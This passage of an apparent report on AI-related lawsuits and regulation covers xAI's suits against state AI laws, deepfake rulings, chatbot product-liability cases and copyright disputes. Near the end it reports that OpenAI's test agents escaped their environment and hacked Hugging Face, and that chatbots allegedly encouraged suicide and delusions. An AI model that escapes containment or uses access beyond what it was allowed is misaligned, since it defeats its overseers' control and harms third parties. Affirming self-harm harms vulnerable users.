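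The compelled-speech claim would be stronger against a law about what chatbots say than it is against this one. This law applied to Grok only because businesses could use Grok to make decisions about people, and xAI's own examples include screening CVs and helping to underwrite mortgages. A bank that turns down applicants because of their race cannot defend itself by arguing that a rejection letter is speech. xAI could reply that Grok is a general-purpose model, so changing how it ranks job applicants might also change what it tells other users. The court has not ruled on any of these arguments.

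The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). A 1964 civil rights statute lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI's equal protection claim therefore made it easy for the department to join.

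The department argued that the law forced companies to discriminate, because they would adjust results for race or sex to avoid being held responsible for unintended disparities between groups. A court that accepted this would also cast doubt on federal employment law, which has restricted practices with unjustified disparate effects since 1971. The department also argued that the diversity exemption authorised discrimination, and called it a "carveout for discriminatory algorithms" in a press release (Justice Department, 2026). But the text that Cooper and colleagues quote covers only systems whose sole purpose is to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, which is easier to defend than choosing from the pool by race.

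### The April order

Accounts of what happened next differ. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a court issued a temporary restraining order. To get one, xAI would normally have had to show that it was likely to win. In fact both sides asked the court to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April without considering whether the law was constitutional. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) has three main terms:

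- Weiser may not investigate or enforce against any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
- This also applies to any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the same legislative session.
- xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after the state finally adopts rules under the old law or its replacement.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) puts xAI's deadline at 11 June, 28 days after Polis signed the new law. But it quotes the order without the words about rulemaking, which probably mean the deadline has not arrived yet.

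The order protects every business, although only xAI sued. If the judge had granted an injunction after a contested hearing, *Trump v. CASA* would probably have limited it to xAI. Weiser gave up little by agreeing. The joint motion said he did not intend to enforce the law until he had finished making rules, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*.

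### The replacement

Rodriguez and other Democrats introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that are a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Those that "materially influence" one |
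| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Checks by deployers | Risk programme and impact assessments | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Known or foreseeable risks of discrimination | None |
| Notice to the person affected | When AI is involved in the decision | Before use, plus an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
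| Challenging a decision | Correct wrong data; appeal to a human if technically feasible | Correct wrong data; human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Rodriguez wanted to restore the impact assessments but dropped the idea because it might have broken the working group's deal. Start-ups and venture capitalists objected that small firms would struggle to carry them out. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told the Miami Herald that assessments can prevent bias before it harms anyone. Under the new law, a rejected applicant has to suspect that something went wrong and ask for a review.

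The replacement is still broader in some ways than the California rules that start on the same day. It covers organisations of any size, and tools that assist a human decision-maker as well as those that replace one (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

Weiser's office has to adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect. It published a draft in August, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The state had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf that such a promise is not binding.

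The April order already gives businesses firmer protection than that promise does. If Weiser adopts the rules in late December, xAI will have until late January to request an injunction, and the court may then take months to rule. The state cannot take action against companies, even later, for violations of the new law that occur up to 14 days after the ruling. As of mid-November, the only docket entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal from the case. The National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot because the new law drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination. xAI can amend its complaint, but it would have to challenge the notice and record-keeping requirements, which are easier for the state to defend.

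### How much the suit contributed to the repeal

xAI's lawsuit hardly affected the text of Colorado's AI bill. Woodruff's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that the bill was virtually identical to the March draft, with one exception. The draft gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before facing penalties, while the bill gave them 60 days and ended the right in 2030. This change made the law stricter, which xAI did not want. Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) shows that the draft had already dropped the impact assessments, risk management policies and reports of discrimination three weeks before xAI sued.

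The suit may have helped the bill pass. Earlier rewrites had failed, and nobody had introduced a new bill when xAI filed its complaint, with about five weeks of the session left. The sponsors said repeal would make the suit moot, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). The suspension of enforcement also weakened supporters of the old law, because they could no longer bring it into effect in June just by blocking the new one. But the bill would probably have passed anyway, because Polis, the state's chamber of commerce and a consumer group on the task force all supported the compromise.

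Rodriguez blamed the technology companies' lobbying money and the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had criticised Colorado's law by name and ordered the Justice Department to sue states. The working group published its draft three months later, so the threat of litigation may have influenced the new law more than xAI's suit did.

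### Four narrower challenges

Other lawsuits concern laws that regulate one use of AI or require one kind of disclosure.

| Case | Law | Main claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Bonta | California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Compelled speech; taking of trade secrets | Injunction denied in March 2026; appeal argued in November |
| xAI v. Ellison | Minnesota's HF 1606, banning "nudification" tools | Restricts speech by its content; too broad | Injunction denied in September 2026; xAI has appealed |
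| Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen | Montana's SB 25, on election deepfakes | Restricts speech by content and viewpoint; vague | Injunction in September 2026, for the plaintiffs only |
| Kohls v. Bonta | California's AB 2839 and AB 2655, on election deepfakes | Restricts political speech; conflicts with Section 230 | Judge ruled against both laws in August 2025 |

Deepfake laws have fared worst in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody ad in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her presidential campaign. California Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills. AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI-made material about candidates near an election and required parodies to carry a label. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material. Kohls sued the day Newsom signed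 the bills, and about two weeks later a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of AB 2839. In August 2025 Mendez held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 prevented California from enforcing AB 2655 against platforms.

The Montana case began when Accountability in State Government, a political committee, used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates for campaign flyers. Three of the candidates complained under the state's deepfake law, and Montana's campaign regulator opened an investigation. He later said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge refused to treat the case as moot. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but held that the law restricted more speech than necessary, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Citing *CASA*, she protected only the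 committee and its treasurer. Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else, although other speakers can now cite her reasoning.

These rulings leave room for some regulation of election deepfakes. A fake recording that gives voters the wrong polling date is much easier to restrict than a parody, because its only purpose is to deceive. But a law broad enough to cover most deceptive political images will also cover satire and exaggeration, which American courts protect strongly.

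xAI has done worse in its own two cases. Minnesota's law bans technology that adds realistic nudity to an image of a person, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that it restricted too much lawful expression. But it filed its suit on 27 July 2026, nearly three months after the governor signed the law and five days before it took effect. The judge refused an emergency order because the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. In September he denied a preliminary injunction for similar reasons, and found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply". He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so Minnesota's victory says little about how a similar ban would fare elsewhere.

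xAI sued over California's AB 2013 three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI said this would reveal trade secrets and compel it to speak. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but said xAI had not shown that its own data or methods were especially sensitive compared with its competitors'. He also thought the summaries could help people decide whether to trust a model, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he found only that xAI was unlikely to win, not that the law is constitutional.

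xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The judges heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* In both states xAI has had to obey the law while it litigates. It got enforcement suspended only in Colorado, where the defendant agreed.

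### When is a model's output speech?

Kohls and the Montana committee used AI to express their own views, so a court can treat the software much as it would a camera. When Grok answers a question, the speaker is harder to identify, because the user did not write the answer and nobody at xAI read it before it appeared.

Developers can argue that they shape a model's answers in advance. xAI says in its Colorado complaint that assembling training data requires deciding which sources to include. It also quotes *Moody v. NetChoice*, which protected platforms' choices about their feeds. People also have a First Amendment right to receive information, and a ban on certain answers could violate that right even if the model itself has no First Amendment rights.

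The opposing argument is that a developer's general choices do not make every output the developer's message. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that handing decisions to an AI tool might weaken the link between the result and any person's expression. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

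If the First Amendment did not apply to any AI output, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, but if it applied fully to all AI output, a state might be unable to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to harm himself. Courts will probably consider what a law targets and how the output is used. An answer about history is close to ordinary speech, while a score that a bank uses to reject an applicant is closer to conduct.

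Disclosure duties raise a different problem because the company is clearly the speaker and objects to what it must say. As with social media warning labels, the outcome may depend on whether the required information counts as factual and uncontroversial. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California calls the training-data summaries it requires "classic commercial speech" (speech connected with selling a product). *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a supporting brief filed by outsiders to the case, argues that commercial speech includes more than advertisements. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that a few large developers control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws can reduce that control.

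Two other Ninth Circuit cases suggest which disclosure requirements may survive First Amendment challenges. In 2024 the court sided with X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the law required platforms to give opinions on controversial subjects. In November 2026 it ruled on California's climate disclosure laws, which business groups had challenged under the First Amendment. Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but the state may not, for now, require reports on other indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* summarises the ruling). In both cases the court was more suspicious of requirements to make judgments or predictions than of requirements to report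 what a company already knows.

On that view, AB 2013 has a good chance of surviving, since where a dataset came from is mostly a matter of fact. Colorado's original law was more vulnerable because it required developers to describe risks of "algorithmic discrimination", a disputed concept. The rewritten law instead requires notice that a company used an automated tool, which is a plain fact. The rewrite made the law much safer from a First Amendment challenge, but removed the duties that were supposed to prevent discrimination.

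### The federal Task Force

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force (Executive Order 14365) to challenge state AI laws that burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal law or are unlawful for other reasons. The administration turned to litigation after failing to get Congress to block such laws.

The intervention in Colorado is the clearest result so far, though it may not have been the Task Force's work. Cooper and colleagues point out that the department's announcement did not mention the Task Force, and that its complaint did not discuss effects on other states. AI Challenge Watch classes the Minnesota and Montana cases as private challenges. The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026, but the list had not been published by the end of April. *Trump administration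 targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration made another proposal against state AI laws in July, which still named Colorado's repealed law as a target.

State AI laws are hard for the Task Force to challenge in court. Federal law overrides state law only where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved the subject for federal law. Congress has not passed a general AI law, and an executive order cannot substitute for one on its own. Claims about interstate commerce are also hard to win, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mainly affected farmers in other states. Equal protection offered grounds for entering the Colorado case because that law was about discrimination, but it would be little use against a law on training data or safety testing. The Task Force may therefore influence states mostly through the threat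 of an expensive lawsuit.

### Anthropic against the Defense Department

Developers have also sued the federal government. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. A company with this label can lose business well beyond its own government contracts, because defence contractors may have to stop using its products in their military work.

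Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction because she thought Anthropic was likely to prove illegal retaliation. But the department had also relied on a second statute, under which challenges go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The label therefore remained partly in force, and neither court had made a final decision.

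Anthropic was unusually well placed to get a quick court order because the government had singled it out, officials had explained their reasons in public, and the harm to its business was immediate. A developer that objects to a general law has to show much more. The case also concerns a different kind of rule from the state laws. If Anthropic ultimately wins, the government will find it harder to punish developers for limiting how the military uses their models, but it could still buy from someone else.

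### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more than Colorado's law did. It bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment and credit, and imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Yet no prominent lawsuit has challenged it directly.

The main reason is procedural. The individual concern test prevents nearly all companies and NGOs from challenging an EU law directly. Member states are exempt from the test, but they have only a little over two months from a law's publication to ask the Court of Justice to annul it. The AI Act was published in July 2024, so the deadline passed that autumn, before most of the Act's duties applied.

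A company can still challenge the AI Act indirectly by contesting a Commission decision, as Amazon did under the Digital Services Act. But the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act began only in August 2026, so companies have had few decisions to contest. The other indirect route is a preliminary reference from a national court to the EU Court of Justice. A court in Sofia made one in 2024, in a case about a telecoms company's automated billing, but the court asked what the AI Act means and did not question its validity.

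Meanwhile, companies have lobbied against the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which is easier than suing. They told the European Commission and national governments that the rules were too burdensome and that the technical standards were not ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules. A lawsuit against the Act itself is more likely once the Commission fines a large developer.

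## What happens when courts apply older law to AI?

Most AI lawsuits depend on laws that predate the widespread use of chatbots. Judges may have to decide whether a chatbot is a product like a car, or whether a model that can reproduce a song contains a copy of it. Companies have already changed their products and paid large sums because of such cases, although few of the rulings bind other courts.

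### A mother's suit against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before they started the company and had since rehired them. She claimed, among other things, that the app was defective and that the company had been negligent, failed to warn of the dangers and deceived its users.

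The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and decides only whether those facts would amount to a legal wrong. On 21 May 2025 Conway let nearly all the claims proceed, including those against Google, which Garcia said had supplied technology and computing power for the app.

One dispute was over product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. American judges have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so people who blamed films or video games for a killing have lost. Conway therefore separated what the characters said from how the company had built the app. Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She had also complained about the app's design, including that it did not check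 ages, that users could not exclude indecent content, and that the company had given its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for the design complaints. The court in *Lemmon v. Snap*, the case about Snapchat's speed filter, had made a similar distinction.

Later summaries disagree about this part of the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says Conway treated the company's language model as a product, while Mondaq says the question remained open. Conway answered it for the purposes of the motion, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas its characters expressed. She did not consider Section 230.

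The company also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she said it had only compared its chatbots to video games and social media, without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that they were. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and objects that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE has a point about the precedents. The post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog stresses the words "at this stage", which left Conway free to change her mind once she had seen evidence. Even if she had later decided that the chatbots' output was speech, a claim that the company should have checked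 ages would have been harder to dismiss as an attack on speech.

Conway never had to decide, because the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. She closed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the deal or ask her to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not public when ABC17 News reported them. A defendant usually cannot appeal straight away when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this one settled first. Lawyers in other states can quote Conway's ruling, but no judge has to follow it.

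### Suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, arguing that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI replied in November that the chatbot had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had thought about suicide for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Causation is therefore the hardest part of the parents' case, because a jury could accept that the design was bad and still doubt that a different one would have saved him.

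In February 2026 a California court put *Raine* and eleven other cases before one judge as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the cases, drawing on the plaintiffs' motion. Five of those concern deaths, and only two of the people who died were under 18. Both companies have introduced parental controls and age checks, but these would not protect the adults.

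Some plaintiffs say ChatGPT contributed to violence against someone other than the user. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while a related case continued in state court, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. The same month, a woman who feared her former boyfriend obtained an order requiring OpenAI to keep his ChatGPT account blocked and give his chat logs to her lawyers. OpenAI had already suspended the account, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

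In a Florida suit over a mass shooting at a university, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). People generally have no legal duty to prevent a stranger's crime, so this defence is stronger than it would be in a case like *Raine*. But the defence is weaker if OpenAI's own systems had flagged the gunman's conversations. A duty to report users to the police would give OpenAI a reason to watch everyone's chats more closely, including those of people who only want to talk about a violent thought.

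### The groups behind the suits

Campaigners planned several of these cases to achieve more than compensation. Tech Justice Law (2026) calls itself a "strategic litigation and advocacy organization". It helped bring Garcia's suit with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that also sues social media companies over harm to children. When Conway let the case proceed, Tech Justice Law's founder issued a joint statement with the Center for Humane Technology, which says it also helped launch the suit. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI, one for the family of a 15-year-old and two for adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

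The groups' aims can conflict with their clients' interests. The groups want a ruling that other courts can use, but a bereaved family may reasonably prefer to settle, and the lawyers must follow the family's instructions. In Garcia's case, the groups got a favourable early ruling and a lot of publicity, but the case did not go to trial.

### What the companies changed

| Company | Date | Change |
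|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | October 2024 | Pop-up messages directing users who mention self-harm to a helpline |
| Character.AI | December 2024 | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
| Character.AI | November 2025 | No open-ended chats for under-18s |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Parental controls in ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | January 2026 | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 |
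| OpenAI | August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger limits on subjects such as suicide |

The lawsuits probably prompted the earliest changes. Character.AI announced its pop-ups when Garcia sued, and OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Later changes had several causes, because regulators and journalists were also asking questions. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors went much further than anything a court had ordered, and came before the settlement, as eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* points out.

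Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October 2026 that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe one.

California legislators have turned part of one side's argument about reasonable design into a general duty, which applies whether or not any court accepts that argument. Garcia campaigned for the law, SB 243, which since January 2026 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue.

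### States sue over broken promises

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They relied mainly on consumer protection law, as New Mexico did in its successful cases against Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that under these laws much may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. A state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so its case is easier to make than the Raines'.

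The states also want judges to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are "aligned with human values". A state court would then be using a statute on misleading advertising to set a major rule about AI research. Such an order is unlikely, because a company can only obey an injunction if it can tell what counts as a violation, and researchers have no accepted test of whether a model is aligned with human values.

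On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, whose experimental agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

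Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on two old legal theories:

- **Unfair competition.** A California statute forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate.
- **Public nuisance.** This doctrine lets the state act against a condition that harms the community at large, such as a polluted river. Bonta says that testing dangerous models without proper controls threatens every computer connected to the internet.

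California Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta had been friendlier a year earlier, in September 2025, when he told Bloomberg that he was "encouraged" by the steps OpenAI had taken after the Raine lawsuit (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)).

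The deception claim is more conventional, because a judge can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. The public nuisance claim is less predictable. California counties used nuisance law to make paint companies pay for removing lead from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend it to a drug company's marketing of opioids. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company harmed that company and not the public. The state's best answer is that the number of incidents suggests a continuing danger. If the nuisance claim succeeds, it would establish that developers can be liable for how they test a model before they sell it, which the product cases do not address.

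A developer should already assume that a judge will examine its design choices, especially those that affect children, and that its public statements about safety may become evidence against it. Warnings sometimes help. In May 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation suit over an accusation ChatGPT made up, partly because OpenAI had told users that the chatbot could be wrong. But none of these rulings settles whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, whether Section 230 covers them, or how a plaintiff can prove that a conversation caused a death.

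### Copyright in the United States

To train language models, developers have to copy enormous collections of text, much of it under copyright. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours "transformative" uses, which do something new with the work instead of replacing it.

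In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library, whether or not it trained on them.

Judge William Alsup treated these acts separately in June 2025:

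1. Training the models was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person who reads books in order to learn to write.
2. Scanning the purchased books was fair use too, since Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with digital ones.
3. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, and a later plan to train on them did not excuse it.

The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, so Alsup did not rule on that.

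He then let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in the pirated collections. That raised the potential damages, because American law allows up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful, and at least $750 in most cases. For about 480,000 books, even the minimum came to more than $350 million. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The deal covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence to train on the books in future.

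Anthropic won on the question that mattered most to the industry but still agreed to one of the largest copyright payments in history. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review either part of the ruling.

Other judges have reasoned differently. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books. He also thought downloading pirated copies had to be judged together with the training it was for. In a third case, a judge held that a company had infringed copyright by using the summaries in a legal database to build a rival search tool. That tool did not generate text, which limits what the ruling implies for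 chatbots.

In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2023, the newspaper says that ChatGPT learned from its articles and can reproduce them almost word for word. *Bartz* left out the issue of reproduction. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the *Times* pursue its main claims, that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright themselves and that they contributed to infringement by users who got the chatbot to produce articles. He dismissed a claim that they had unfairly appropriated the paper's news reporting. OpenAI says that such copying is a rare fault and that the *Times* manipulated the chatbot to obtain its examples. If a jury finds that readers can use ChatGPT in place of a subscription, the fourth factor, harm to the market, would weigh much more heavily against OpenAI than it did against Anthropic.

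### Copyright in Germany and the rest of the EU

EU law has no general doctrine of fair use, but the 2019 Copyright Directive has an exception for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Under Article 4, anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, so the EU legislature evidently thought the exception could cover AI training.

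GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, found a way around the exception. It sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. OpenAI said that its models store statistical patterns, not texts, and that users are responsible for what they ask the chatbot to write.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. The judges reasoned that if a simple request can make the model reproduce the lyrics, the model must contain them in some form, and that this is a copy even if it is spread across billions of numbers. They held that the copyright exception for copies needed for analysis does not cover a lasting copy inside the finished model. They also held OpenAI responsible for the chatbot's answers because it had chosen the training data and built the model.

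A week before the Munich ruling, in a case about an image generator, the High Court in London held that a model which does not store the works is not itself an infringing copy. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the German judges had proof that the model could reproduce the lyrics. The Munich ruling came from a court of first instance, was open to appeal, and does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU.

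The Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU. In April 2025 a Hungarian court sent it a preliminary reference in *Like Company v. Google*. A news publisher had complained that Google's chatbot summarised its article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked whether training a model involves copying, and whether the exception in Article 4 covers it. It also asked whether the chatbot's answer makes the article available to the public, and whether Google is responsible when a user asks for that answer. The facts are not ideal for deciding the training question. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its news, so the Court could resolve the dispute over the summary without saying much about training.

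### Copyright in India

ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. It objected to the use of its reports in training and said that ChatGPT had attributed invented stories to it. The court identified four questions: whether storing ANI's material for training infringes copyright, whether using it to answer users does, whether either counts as fair dealing, and whether an Indian court can hear the case when OpenAI's servers are abroad. Publishers and music companies joined in support of ANI. The court appointed two experts to advise it, and they disagreed about training.

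OpenAI replied that it uses facts and patterns of language, which nobody owns, and that it had already put ANI's website on a list of sites to avoid. But Indian law gives it a narrower defence than American law does. Fair dealing covers only certain purposes, such as private research, criticism and reporting current events, and training a commercial product does not fit easily into any of them.

In December 2025 a government-appointed committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to. The owner could not refuse, but developers would have to pay royalties once they earned money from the model. If Parliament enacted this, much of ANI's case could become irrelevant to future training.

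### May a developer train on protected text without permission?

| | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Fair use, case by case | Exception for text and data mining | Fair dealing, for listed purposes |
| Text obtained lawfully | Yes in *Bartz*, but other judges give more weight to market harm | Yes, unless the owner has opted out, if Article 4 covers training | Undecided at the end of 2025 |
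| Pirated text | Keeping a library of it infringes copyright, according to *Bartz* | No, because the exception requires lawful access | Undecided at the end of 2025 |
| A model that can recite the text | Not decided in *Bartz*; at issue in the *New York Times* case | Infringes copyright, according to the Munich court | Undecided at the end of 2025 |

In the US, whether developers may copy work to train AI depends on how the copying affects the market, while in Europe it depends on whether the owner objected in time. An American author who dislikes training must therefore sue and prove harm. A European author can put a notice on a website, which takes little effort but doesn't affect copies developers have already made. The Indian proposal would replace the right to refuse with a payment.

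A company that sells one model worldwide will tend to follow the strictest of these rules where it can. It can buy or license its training texts, obey opt-outs and test whether the model reproduces those texts. Testing is probably the most useful precaution, because such reproduction helped GEMA win and is central to the *Times*'s case. At the end of 2025, neither the Court of Justice, the Delhi court nor any American appeals court had ruled on whether training a chatbot needs permission.

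Copyright does not protect a person's face or voice, so Indian actors and singers have relied on personality rights, which judges developed from privacy and other existing law without a specific statute. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred the use of AI to imitate the actor Anil Kapoor for commercial gain, and in 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh against voice cloning. Such orders often bind unknown people as well as the named defendants. A developer can safely conclude that it should not sell a celebrity's cloned voice in India without consent. But these were interim orders, usually made with little argument from the other side, and they leave it unclear when parody is allowed.

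### Credit scores in Europe

The third group of cases concerns software that makes decisions about people. European judges did have a relevant law for these cases, though it was not written for modern AI. Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and the company must provide safeguards such as the chance to have a human review the result.

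SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that only the bank made a decision.

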